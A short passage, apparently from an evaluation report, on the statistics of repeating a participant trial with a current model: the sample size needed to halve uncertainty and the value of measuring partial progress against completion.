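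Repeating the trial with a current model would address this directly, but halving the standard uncertainty at the same completion rates would take about 600 people. Measuring how far each participant gets would take fewer people, because participants who make some progress add information even if they don't finish. The evaluator would then need evidence of how partial progress relates to eventual success, and an eight-week trial in which nine people finished can provide little of it.
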